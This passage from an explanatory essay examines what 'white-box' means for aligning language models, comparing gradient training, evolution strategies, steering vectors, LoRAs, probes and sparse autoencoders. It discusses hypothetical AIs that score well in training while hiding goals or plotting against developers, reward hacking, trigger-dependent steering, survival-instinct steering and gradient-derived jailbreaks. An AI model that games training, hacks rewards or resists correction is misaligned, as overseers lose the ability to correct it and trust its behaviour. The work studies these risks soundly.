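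These experiments give Pope's claim about control limited support. GRPO mostly changed behaviour on the task in training. For instance, training on mathematics moved the model's output probabilities on chemistry questions by 0.62 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions) under evolution strategies and by only 0.01 under GRPO. But the ratio of off-task to on-task drift varied so much across three runs that the difference in averages, 0.53 against 0.23, is weak evidence. The IFEval result goes the other way. Qiu and colleagues also report that when they trained models to be concise without an extra penalty, models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward, while those trained with evolution strategies kept giving reasonable answers. If that holds more widely, the black-box optimiser is better at avoiding a failure that matters a lot for alignment.

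Researchers usually give up gradients to save memory, since backpropagation has to store activations. AGZO's summary of earlier work puts MeZO's saving at roughly a factor of four, while *FZOO* (2025) gives a figure of up to twelve. *DistZO2* (2025) describes zeroth-order systems that fine-tune models of up to 175 billion parameters with 18 GB of GPU memory by keeping most of the model in the computer's main memory.

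Fine-tuning without backpropagation is noisier and slower. *OAT-Rephrase* (2025) lists higher variance, slower convergence and sometimes worse final results than LoRA or full fine-tuning. *StructZO* (2026) uses up to 11.2 times less memory than Adam, the standard gradient-based optimiser, but tries 100 directions for each update. In *GRZO* (2026), fine-tuning a model of 8 or 13 billion parameters on a single task took four to eight hours on a machine with eight GPUs. That is practical, so developers can choose to avoid backpropagation.

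### The search and the thing it changes

Evolution strategies produce new weights, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but they are still black-box by the optimisation criterion because they don't differentiate through the model. Some developers of such methods also describe them this way. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) refers to a "black-box viewpoint" that separates optimisation from how the model works internally.

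By the access criterion, evolution strategies are instead white-box, because the software has to write to every weight. Belrose's remark about the brain's reward system implies the same, if the test is whether a method writes directly to the circuitry. The comparison with children doesn't settle the question, because parents can't use evolution strategies or backpropagation. Evolution strategies would require adding chosen noise to each of a child's synapses, scoring the result and then restoring the original brain.

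Pope and Belrose probably need the narrower reading. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a critical response, objects that evolution also had "white-box" access to human brains and still produced people who pursue other things than spreading their genes. If white-box means being able to alter the design, this is a fair comparison. If it means differentiating, natural selection is a black-box optimiser that works by trial and error, and the comparison fails at that point. (Pope rejects it anyway, on the grounds that evolution and machine learning differ in too many of the details that explain their results.)

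Everyone considers prompt engineering by hand black-box. But software can also hold the weights fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to the input, which shows how to change the prompt. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 that began with gradients from an open model worked roughly this way. Under the optimisation criterion, this search is white-box, even though it produces text that anyone can paste into a chat window.

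Calling both this search and fine-tuning white-box hides a difference between them, which the model y = w₂ · w₁ · x from the previous section brings out. Its two copies had weights of 1 and 2, and of 4 and 0.5, and gave identical answers. At x = 1, with a target of 3, the rate of change of the loss with respect to the *input* is

∂L/∂x = (y − 3) · w₂ · w₁ = −2

for both copies. Someone with no access to the weights could find it by querying x = 0.9 and x = 1.1. The rates for the *weights* differ between the copies, and queries to the unchanged models can't reveal them. So gradients for the input save effort, while gradients for the weights also carry information that the answers don't contain. Language models complicate this a little. Their software differentiates with respect to the lists of numbers that stand for tokens, and a customer who can only type text cannot try values between one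 token and the next.

Some methods combine gradients with trial and error. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* takes its direction from an ordinary gradient and then adds two forward passes, which lengthen each iteration by about 5%. It is white-box by this criterion because it needs a backward pass.

### What a low loss leaves open

In the September essay, Belrose argues that gradient descent is not just efficient but "almost impossible to trick", because all of an AI's thoughts enter into the computation. She argues that if an AI were secretly planning to kill its developers, training would almost surely make such planning less likely.

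The chain rule supports only part of this. For training examples x₁ to xₙ, and a model that gives answers f(x), the gradient is

∇L = Σ (∂L/∂f(xᵢ)) · (∂f(xᵢ)/∂θ).

Every computation that affects an answer to one of these examples enters the sum, but the sum covers no other inputs. If changing a weight would alter only the model's behaviour in situations that never come up in training, the rate for that weight is zero and the update doesn't change it.

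*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* describes a worse case, in which a capable AI wants something unrelated to what people want and understands that it has to score well in training to get it. Gradient descent will improve the AI's ability to score well, but it has no particular tendency to change the AI's goal, because many different goals would lead to the same high score. Even perfectly precise optimisation can therefore leave open what the model has learned.

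Pope and Belrose have two answers. One, in the November essay, is that a secret plot takes up neural circuitry, which training can dismantle and reuse for something that improves performance directly. This is plausible when the plot contributes nothing to performance and the circuitry could be put to better use. It is less convincing when the AI scores well because it is plotting, which is the case the critics have in mind.

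Belrose thinks that internalising a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations, and that researchers can study how networks behave in those situations. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), she and Pope dispute the argument that training will probably produce a bad goal because so many goals are compatible with good behaviour in training. They point out that the same reasoning implies that networks can't learn arithmetic. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of numbers. Almost all of the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong nearly everywhere else, but networks trained this way still generalise to new problems.

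Training finds good solutions even though bad ones are within reach. Another team deliberately trained networks to fit their training data perfectly and fail on everything else. These networks scored below 53% on a two-way classification test, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training passed close to many such solutions but ended at a different one that scored 98.5%. Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favours functions that generalise in the way people want.

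That is good evidence against inferring what a network will learn by counting possibilities. It is also a different argument from the one about white boxes. It concerns which solutions training tends to find, and gradient-free training may find similar ones. Hoy and colleagues used 200 training examples per task and tested on 500 to 2,000 others, and evolution strategies did about as well as GRPO. (Both started from a model that had already learned a great deal from text, by gradient descent, so this doesn't show that trial and error would generalise as well from scratch.)

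The addition test also used new problems of a familiar kind. The critics worry about situations that developers can't include in training, such as one in which an AI really could seize power. Belrose and Pope cite research showing that training performance predicted test performance well even on fairly different data, but they accept that it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate far from the training examples.

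They also doubt that there is any fact about what an AI "really" wants beyond how it behaves across situations. Even if they are right, a developer still has to find out how it behaves. If the medical chatbot has learned to say "No" whenever a patient mentions stress, it will wrongly contradict the next patient who really did faint from stress. The developer could discover this by thinking of such a case and testing it, or by examining the activations that lead to the "No", but gradient descent doesn't require the developer to do either.

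## White-box as acting on internal representations

Under the representation criterion, a method is white-box if it directly reads or changes activations. Training a probe on the activations that produce the medical chatbot's "No" is white-box. Fine-tuning the chatbot on better replies isn't, because it uses activations only to compute a gradient.

This criterion is probably the closest of the four to how researchers now use the terms. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as the user's gender, and tested ways to extract it. They call a technique black-box if it uses only input and output tokens, even when the investigator writes the start of the model's answer. Their white-box techniques work on activations. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a model makes things up, reserves "white-box"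 for detectors that use signals such as hidden states (another name for activations) and attention maps. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), the black-box audit varies the input text, while the white-box audit varies the activations.

Some of these definitions mention access, but they mostly mean access to activations. Unlike the access criterion, the representation criterion separates steering and probing from training on outputs alone. This distinction is useful in practice because a developer who fine-tunes a chatbot has to decide which answers are good, while one who steers it also has to decide which layer to change, at which tokens and in which direction. She can get any of these wrong even if she is right about the answers.

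### How researchers compute a steering vector

The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". It runs the model on each prompt, records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs to get a less noisy vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still follows their recipe, which has five steps:

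1. The researcher collects multiple-choice questions about a behaviour. One question tells the model that its developers want it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents. She makes two copies of each question, one ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer.
2. The software runs the model on both copies and records the *residual stream* at the answer letter. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to, and for each token it is a list of several thousand numbers.
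3. The software subtracts the second recording from the first and averages the differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector v.
4. The researcher repeats this for every layer and tests each vector on 50 questions that she has held back. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, layer 13 and its neighbours worked best.
5. While the model writes, the software adds m · v to the residual stream at that layer, for every token after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier m strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

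Suppose the medical chatbot's activations were only two numbers long, and a researcher had two pairs of statements, each with one statement in which the chatbot keeps its advice and one in which it retracts it. The activations are (2.0, 1.0) and (1.5, 3.1) when it keeps the advice, and (1.0, 1.2) and (0.5, 2.9) when it retracts it. The differences are (1.0, −0.2) and (1.0, 0.2), so their average is v = (1, 0). With a multiplier of 0.5, the software adds (0.5, 0) to the activations at every token.

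Averaging removed the second number because it varied from pair to pair, but it can't remove a difference that is the same in every pair. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates formality with a prompt pair that contrasts drafting a professional email with texting a friend. A vector made from many pairs like that would probably also capture something about emails and friends. Panickssery and colleagues reduced this problem by using pairs that differ in a single letter.

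Their vectors worked for most of the behaviours tested. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer that accepts correction was 0.45 with a multiplier of −1, 0.57 without steering and 0.83 with a multiplier of 1. For answers showing a survival instinct, the figures were 0.28, 0.35 and 0.63. Steering hardly changed sycophancy (0.56, 0.63 and 0.60), and large multipliers made the model's writing worse.

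The recipe computes a vector using only forward passes, so the vector is black-box by the optimisation criterion, which makes fine-tuning white-box. By the representation criterion, the vector is white-box and fine-tuning is black-box. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning the smaller model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two GPUs.

### Activations that no prompt produces

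There is also a mathematical argument for separating steering from black-box methods. A model accepts a limited number of tokens at a time, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one set of activations, so prompts can reach only isolated points in the space of possible activations.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely (with probability 1 over the model's random initial weights) moves the activations into one of these gaps. The theorem covers vectors computed by averaging differences, as in the recipe above. Someone could deliberately choose a vector that makes the activations at one token match those from a different prompt, but the activations at the next token would almost surely not match.

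The theorem concerns exact matches, so a prompt would not count if it only brought the activations within a millionth of the steered ones, or if it produced the same text through different activations. The main lesson Mishra and colleagues draw for safety testing is that breaking a model's safety training by steering it doesn't show that a user could do so with a prompt.

The theorem distinguishes steering from prompting, but it gives no reason to class fine-tuning with prompting. Similar reasoning would probably apply to a small random change to the weights, which also moves the activations off the isolated points that the original model can reach.

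### A steering vector as a change of bias

The main objection to the representation criterion is that changing a model's weights affects its answers only by changing its activations. If "acting on internal representations" means changing them, fine-tuning does it too.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make this precise. Many of the steps inside a language model multiply an incoming list of activations h by a matrix W and add a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias:

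h′ = Wh + b.

Steering at this point adds m · v to the result, and the terms can be regrouped:

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv).

The right-hand side is the same step with a different bias. Biases are parameters that ordinary training adjusts, so a developer could add mv to the stored bias, save the file and get the same activations without any steering software.

The table compares this with two ways of changing weights. LoRA adds the low-rank product of two thin matrices, B and A, to W. The last column assumes a step with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, and a LoRA rank of 8.

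| | New output | Shift in the activations | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | (W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb) | m(ΔWh + Δb) | 16,004,000 |
| LoRA | (W + mBA)h + b | mBAh | 64,000 |
| Steering vector | Wh + (b + mv) | mv | 4,000 |

All three add a shift to the activations. The shift from a steering vector is the same for every h, while the other two shifts depend on h.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) seems to contradict this, because it says a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights". The disagreement is about whether "weights" includes biases. A matrix turns an input of zeros into an output of zeros, so no change to W alone can add the same vector to the output for every input. Many language models have no bias in these steps, so a developer would have to add one. The equivalence also requires steering at every token. Panickssery and colleagues steer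 only after the prompt, whereas a bias applies to the prompt as well.

Another common form of steering removes a direction instead of adding one. If d is a direction of length 1, the software replaces h with h − d(dᵀh), which subtracts however much of d the activations contain. With d = (1, 0), for example, (1, 2) becomes (0, 2). As *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* explains, this does go into the matrix, without any bias:

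W′ = W − ddᵀW.

A developer can apply this edit every time the model answers, or make it once in each matrix that writes to the residual stream and save the edited weights. Both methods produce the same activations.

### Response curves for the three forms

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the three forms behave alike in practice. They trained a weight update, a LoRA and a steering vector to strengthen a trait, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and at layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They then varied the multiplier m and measured two outcomes.

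To measure *preference*, they took a question with two prepared answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite, and calculated the logarithm of the ratio of the answers' probabilities. To measure *utility*, meaning how well the model still does the task, they added the two probabilities and calculated the log odds of the sum. If the model gives the answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, preference is log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 and utility is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. This is a narrow measure of utility, since a model could write a good third answer.

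The curves had similar shapes for all three forms. Preference rose roughly linearly while m was small, then flattened out. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as m moved away from 0 in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that training leaves activations concentrated in a certain region, and that a large shift in any form pushes them out of it, so the later layers no longer process them reliably. A formula based on this idea fits most of the curves closely, but it has nine adjustable constants for each preference curve, so the similar shapes are better evidence than the fit.

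They also scored the models on the traits themselves. In the table, the first three interventions come from supervised training, and the last is an average difference computed from contrasting examples.

| | Gemma: psychopathy test | Gemma: power-seeking (0–4) | Qwen: psychopathy test | Qwen: power-seeking (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 50% | 1.87 | 50% | 2.24 |
| Weight update | 100% | 3.50 | 97% | 3.53 |
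| LoRA | 100% | 3.41 | 99% | 3.05 |
| Trained vector | 97% | 3.30 | 97% | 3.58 |
| Average-difference vector | 53% | 2.95 | 55% | 3.17 |

The trained vector did about as well as the weight update, with a small fraction of the parameters. But the two kinds of vector produced very different scores on the psychopathy test, although the software applies both in the same way. In this experiment, how the change was found mattered much more than whether it was a vector or a matrix.

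The weight update and the LoRA changed only one matrix, in the same layer that the vector steered, so this experiment is weak evidence about full fine-tuning, which changes every layer.

### Shifts that depend on the input

The smallest example of the difference between a vector and a matrix has W equal to the identity and no bias, so that the step passes its input through unchanged. Take the vector (0.5, 0) from the chatbot example, and compare it with the rank-one update

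ΔW = (0.5, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ.

The update uses (1, 0) to read the first number of the input and (0.5, 0) to add half of that number to the first place.

| Input | Output with the vector | Output with the rank-one update |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) |
| (0, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | (−0.5, 2) | (−1.5, 2) |

A developer who tried only the input (1, 2) would conclude that the vector and the update were the same. On (0, 2) only the vector has an effect, and on (−1, 2) they push in opposite directions. If the first number tracks how firmly the chatbot holds to its advice, the vector makes it firmer in every conversation, while the update exaggerates whatever is already there, so a chatbot about to give in would give in more readily.

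A different rank-one update, (0.5, 0)(0, 0.5)ᵀ, uses the second number instead. That number is 2 in all three rows, so the update adds (0.5, 0) to each, as the vector does. It would not match the vector for an input with a different second number. So whether a weight change acts like a steering vector depends partly on which inputs the model receives.

### Steering and fine-tuning in a whole layer

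Layers in real models do more than multiply by one matrix. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compare steering with fine-tuning in a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately. In most current models it computes

m = φ(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h), y = W₃m,

where φ is a fixed curve applied to each number, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and m now stands for the MLP's intermediate activations.

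Their comparison is first-order, meaning that it keeps only the effects proportional to the size of a small change. If the software steers the input of the MLP by Δh, the output changes by about

W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h) ⊙ (W₁Δh) + φ(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂Δh)].

If fine-tuning changes the three matrices instead, the output changes by about

(ΔW₃)m + W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ (W₂h) ⊙ (ΔW₁h) + φ(W₁h) ⊙ (ΔW₂h)].

The brackets have the same form, with W₁Δh in place of ΔW₁h and W₂Δh in place of ΔW₂h, though a single Δh usually can't match both weight changes exactly. Fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔW₃)m. Steering before the MLP can't reproduce this term in general, because its effects still pass through the old W₃. For example, if W₃ writes only to the first of two output numbers, nothing added to h will change the second, but a new W₃ can.

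Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term. Adila and colleagues steer even later, after the layer has added the MLP's output back to the residual stream. That position also covers the layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens. In one of their Llama models, the MLP's output was only about 40–70% as large as the whole layer's output.

Adila and colleagues steered at this position in every layer of four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and long-context processing came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. Their method trained about 0.04% as many parameters as the models have. On the two smallest models, it beat a LoRA with more than ten times as many trainable parameters.

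This is strong evidence that people can get most of the benefit of fine-tuning without changing the original weights, but the method called steering here is quite different from adding a fixed vector. It replaces the internal representation h with h + Bφ(Ah), where A and B are thin matrices trained by gradient descent, so the shift depends on the input, as it does with LoRA. Training one fixed vector per layer instead left average accuracy 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. The largest drop on any test was 11.8 points, for a Qwen model on a long-context task where the input-dependent version lost 3.1 points.

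They also prove that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions. A simple case is a layer that takes one number x and returns x + F(x), where F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The output includes x because the layer adds F(x) to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

- Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight gives x + αF(x) for some α. At x = −1 the result is always −1.
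- Linear steering after the layer gives β(x + F(x)) for some β. The result at x = 1 is always −2 times the result at x = −1.
- Doing both gives γ₁x + γ₂F(x), with free choice of both numbers.

Suppose the target function is 3x, which is 3 at x = 1 and −3 at x = −1. Fine-tuning can't produce it, because it can't change the −1. Steering can't either, because that would require (−2)(−3) = 3. Combining the two does produce it, with γ₁ = 3 and γ₂ = 0.

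The proof holds F fixed and looks at one layer. Fine-tuning a real model can also change F and every other layer, which may make up for much of the restriction. Adila and colleagues trained a LoRA and their steering method together, with a constraint that kept the two from learning the same thing. The combination beat full fine-tuning in some cases, such as 38.8% against 37.0% on a mathematics test with the Qwen model, and fell short in others, such as 31.1% against 32.2% on the same test with the smallest Llama model. The methods do differ in what they can express, but the difference doesn't seem to affect results much on tests like these.

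### LoRA fine-tunes that act like steering vectors

Some fine-tuning produces nearly the same shift in a model's internal representations on every input. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalise in surprising ways. For example, a model trained only to pick the riskier of two options later describes itself as a risk-taker, though no training example mentioned its attitude to risk.

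They trained rank-64 LoRAs on Gemma 3 12B, often in a single layer. A LoRA of that rank can shift activations in 64 independent directions. They then recorded the shift at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 shifts were almost all parallel, including those from the unrelated passage, so the LoRA was using little more than one direction.

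Wang and colleagues conclude that these LoRAs "are secretly steering vectors". But their measure of parallelism ignores length and treats opposite directions as the same, so it doesn't show that the shift was constant. The rank-one update in the example above also writes along a single line, but it differs from a steering vector on two of the three inputs.

A better test is to average the shifts and add the result as a fixed vector in place of the LoRA. When Wang and colleagues did this for a task about inferring a mathematical function, the model still generalised in the surprising way, though less reliably than with the LoRA. They also trained vectors from scratch, which did as well as or better than the LoRAs on the risk task and two others.

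In one of their experiments, a fixed shift produced behaviour that depended on the prompt. They trained a vector to make the model choose the risky option only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the same vector to the last token every time, with or without the trigger, and the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind. They think the vector changes how strongly later attention steps draw on the trigger's tokens, which has an effect only if the trigger is there.

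Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* that fixed vectors work surprisingly well for mathematics. They trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and left the original weights unchanged. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching reinforcement learning on all its weights. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors raised the score from 29.3% to 79.9%, compared with 86.5% for full training and 85.4% for a LoRA of rank 4. In most cases where vectors fell short, a LoRA closed nearly all the gap, perhaps because its shifts can vary with the input.

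Some LoRAs cannot be reduced to a vector. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), a rank-1 LoRA recovered 73–90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning on reasoning tests. Steering with its directions gave inconclusive results. Shifts had to be more than 50 times the normal size of the activations to have much effect, and at that size "Wait" kept interrupting the model's output.

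In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) systematically turn LoRAs into vectors. They multiply a LoRA by a strength s and calculate how fast a layer's activations change as s rises from zero. This rate differs from prompt to prompt, so they average it over many prompts and use the average as a steering vector. In the two-number example, the first rank-one update shifts (1, 2) by (0.5, 0) and doesn't shift (0, 2), so the average is (0.25, 0), which is off by 0.25 for both. Kunda and colleagues prove limits on this error and on the error from treating the effect of s as linear.

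They trained three small models to use elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, separately and in combination. The table gives the share of answers that showed the requested style, averaged over the models.

| | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAs in all layers | 74.2% | 94.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| Vector from the LoRAs, one layer | 20.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
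| Average-difference vector, one layer | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |

The LoRAs acted in every layer and the vectors in only one, so the fall from 78.2% to 42.6% can't be attributed to the loss of input-dependence alone. The two vectors are easier to compare, since both are fixed and act in a single layer. The one from fine-tuning did better for all three styles.

### Storage, input and search

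These results suggest three ways to distinguish changing weights from changing activations: where the change is stored, whether its effect depends on the input, and how someone found it.

Where a change is stored is the weakest basis for classifying alignment methods, because the same intervention would be classified differently depending on where it was saved. A developer can add a constant vector to a bias, or build the removal of a direction into a weight matrix, and get the same activations as with run-time steering. Run-time steering is convenient because she can switch it off or adjust its strength between conversations, but Xu and colleagues adjusted the strength of LoRAs and weight updates in the same way.

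Dependence on the input doesn't separate weights from activations, though it is a real mathematical difference, as the example with (1, 2) and (0, 2) shows. Biases are weights, and their effect is constant. Removing a direction is a standard form of activation steering, and its effect depends on the input, as does the effect of the trained steering of Adila and colleagues. Sorting methods by input dependence would put both of these steering methods with LoRA, and would put bias training with steering vectors.

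The remaining difference is how each group found the change. Panickssery and colleagues chose examples of a behaviour, recorded the activations and computed a direction from them. Sinii and colleagues chose a reward for correct answers and used gradient descent to find the numbers, as they would when training weights. Their procedure doesn't measure what the activations have in common across examples, or require anyone to have examined them.

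If the representation criterion applies to how a method searches for a change, the objection that all changes to weights also change activations no longer applies. The criterion then gives some unfamiliar labels. Steering vectors trained only on outputs count as black-box, and a direction found by contrasting activations remains white-box even after a developer has written it into the weights. Many researchers would resist the first label because they call any method that adds a vector to activations white-box.

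The unfamiliar labels match a difference in what can go wrong. A vector trained on outputs can take the same shortcuts as any other fine-tuning. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), found that the vector in the last layer worked mostly on the first word of the answer, by making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. A vector trained on the chatbot example could likewise just make "No" more likely. A vector computed from contrasting examples can instead pick up whatever else differs between the two sets.

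Probing is the easiest method to classify because a probe doesn't change the model, so the objection about weights doesn't apply. Training weights with a loss on activations is harder to classify because the search uses both activations and gradients.

None of this requires anyone to interpret the activations correctly. The researcher who computed v = (1, 0) may believe it stands for keeping to sound advice when it stands for disagreeing with whoever is speaking, but the software would add it to the chatbot's activations in the same way.

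## White-box as reliance on structure a person can interpret

Whether the mistake about v = (1, 0) matters depends on how the researcher uses the vector. If she only wants the chatbot to stop giving in, she can test the steered chatbot on new conversations without saying what the vector stands for. But if she tells a hospital that the chatbot is safe because she has strengthened its attachment to sound advice, her assurance depends on a false description of the vector.

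The interpretability criterion reserves "white-box" for methods that need a correct, human-understandable account of something inside the model. Nate Soares, unlike Pope, had this sort of understanding in mind when he replied to Pope and Belrose in December 2023 in *Quick takes on AI is easy to control*. He agrees that having the weights is a reason for hope, but thinks interpretability research moves too slowly for people to count on it.

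Soares also worries about the order of discoveries. He thinks researchers could eventually work out what happens inside AIs, and that they have large advantages over people who study brains. But someone who begins to understand a network will probably notice first that parts of its design are inefficient or that it does the same work twice. Fixing these problems makes AI more capable, and Soares strongly expects this to happen well before anyone understands enough to align the result. He therefore thinks that understanding AIs can lead to alignment only if people stop advancing capabilities in the meantime, even though their growing understanding makes those advances easier.

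This is a forecast, and the research in this section does little to test it. That research has mostly produced monitors and steering tools, but a company that used it to find a better architecture might well keep that secret. The forecast does show why someone might care about the strict criterion. Fine-tuning a chatbot on better answers doesn't require first discovering anything about its internals, so the ordering problem doesn't arise.

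### A test of dependence on meaning

By this criterion, a method is white-box if it relies on a claim about what some internal part of the model means and would fail if that claim were false. If someone shuffled all the names and descriptions people have attached to a model's internals but left the numbers unchanged, a method that still worked would not depend on what those parts mean.

The prank does not affect gradient descent, because the loss on the chatbot's answer is the same as before, and so is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight.

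A probe needs labelled examples and a signal that a simple classifier can read. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, and describes probes trained to detect it. The labels apply to examples of the model's behaviour, so shuffling the names of its internal parts would not affect the probe. The probe does rely on a correlation, since the signal must continue to accompany reward hacking in new cases.

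*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model *uses* what the probe reads, which is a stronger claim that people often want to make. Suppose the medical chatbot's activations are (h₁, h₂), its score for "No" is 2h₁, and h₁ and h₂ are equal in every conversation. A probe on h₂ will predict the "No" perfectly, but setting h₂ to zero won't change the score, which depends only on h₁.

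This probe is black-box by the interpretability criterion when it is used as an alarm. It becomes white-box when a developer treats h₂ as controlling whether the chatbot stands firm and tries to intervene there, although the intervention would fail in this example.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns, and where its labels come from

Sparse autoencoders depend on meaning much more, at least as people usually use them. A common version takes a list of activations h and computes a list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild h from them:

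f = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Df + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts all of these to reduce

|h − ĥ|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, so the same activations can be rebuilt in several ways, and the second term favours the ones with little activity.

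For example, take three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activations (2.2, 1.6). The first two features can rebuild these activations exactly with strengths of 2.2 and 1.6, a total of 3.8. The first and third can too, with strengths of 1 and 2, since (1, 0) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). Their total is 3, which is lower, so training leads to the second pair.

The calculation doesn't show what the third feature represents, so somebody has to work that out afterwards, usually by reading the passages on which the feature is most active, or by having a language model read them and label the feature. If the label is "yielding to a confident speaker", a developer might subtract the feature whenever the chatbot talks to a patient, which leaves (1, 0). But if the feature is actually active whenever people describe their own symptoms, she has made the chatbot give less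 weight to what patients tell it.

The label matters here because she used it to choose the feature. She could instead have tried subtracting each feature in turn and kept the edit that gave the best replies. The software would perform the same subtraction, but the method would be black-box by this criterion, because shuffling the labels would not change which edit she kept.

### Are the labels right?

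Early results made labelling features look easier than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers in 2023 found a feature for "God" in a very small network, but were then disappointed when they studied larger models more closely. A feature that people had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. This is probably partly because people label a feature based on its strongest activations, though most of its activations are weaker.

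Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points found different features. Random versions also matched fully trained ones on two standard tests, one of reading information from a few features and one of changing the model's behaviour through them. Passing those tests is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a unit the model itself computes with, though the result doesn't prove that the trained features are meaningless.

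More encouraging evidence came in late 2026 from individual neurons, which many researchers had given up on as units of explanation. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, that about 90% of "neuron poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, counted separately) have one main function, often with smaller related ones, and about 7% have two. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi calls the work solid but in some ways overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

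testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, summarises Goodfire's other evidence. In one kind of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions predicted when neurons would be active. The post also recalls that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text could still be wrong there.

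A more direct check is to choose a neuron by its description and test whether it works as intended. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with openly available models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron they study adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so it acts as a steering vector that turns on in certain contexts. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons based on three kinds of information: the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what they contribute to the output.

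The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained vectors for steering the model. Labels this useful can't be mostly wrong, and the steering results suggest that the neurons affect what the model does. But meeting the strict criterion can make detection worse, so a developer who only needs to detect harmful text will often do better with a trained classifier that doesn't depend on an interpretation of the model's internals.

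### Steerling-8B: names before numbers

Madsen and colleagues blame the trouble with labels on looking for meaning after training, when nothing in training required the model to have parts with meanings. Their company, Guide Labs, instead trained a language model built around concepts that people can name. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the model's first release in February, and the later paper describes how the team made it.

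The Steerling-8B team prepared descriptions of parts of the model before training it. Their software split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, and a language model assigned the passages about 500 million short tags. The team clustered and filtered these tags into a library of over 33,000 concepts, each with a label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words. They then trained a second model to mark the concepts in more than a trillion tokens of training text, and trained Steerling-8B on the marked text.

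The main network comes first, and a concept module sits between it and the last layer, which gives each possible token a score. The module makes the score for a token y a sum,

ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

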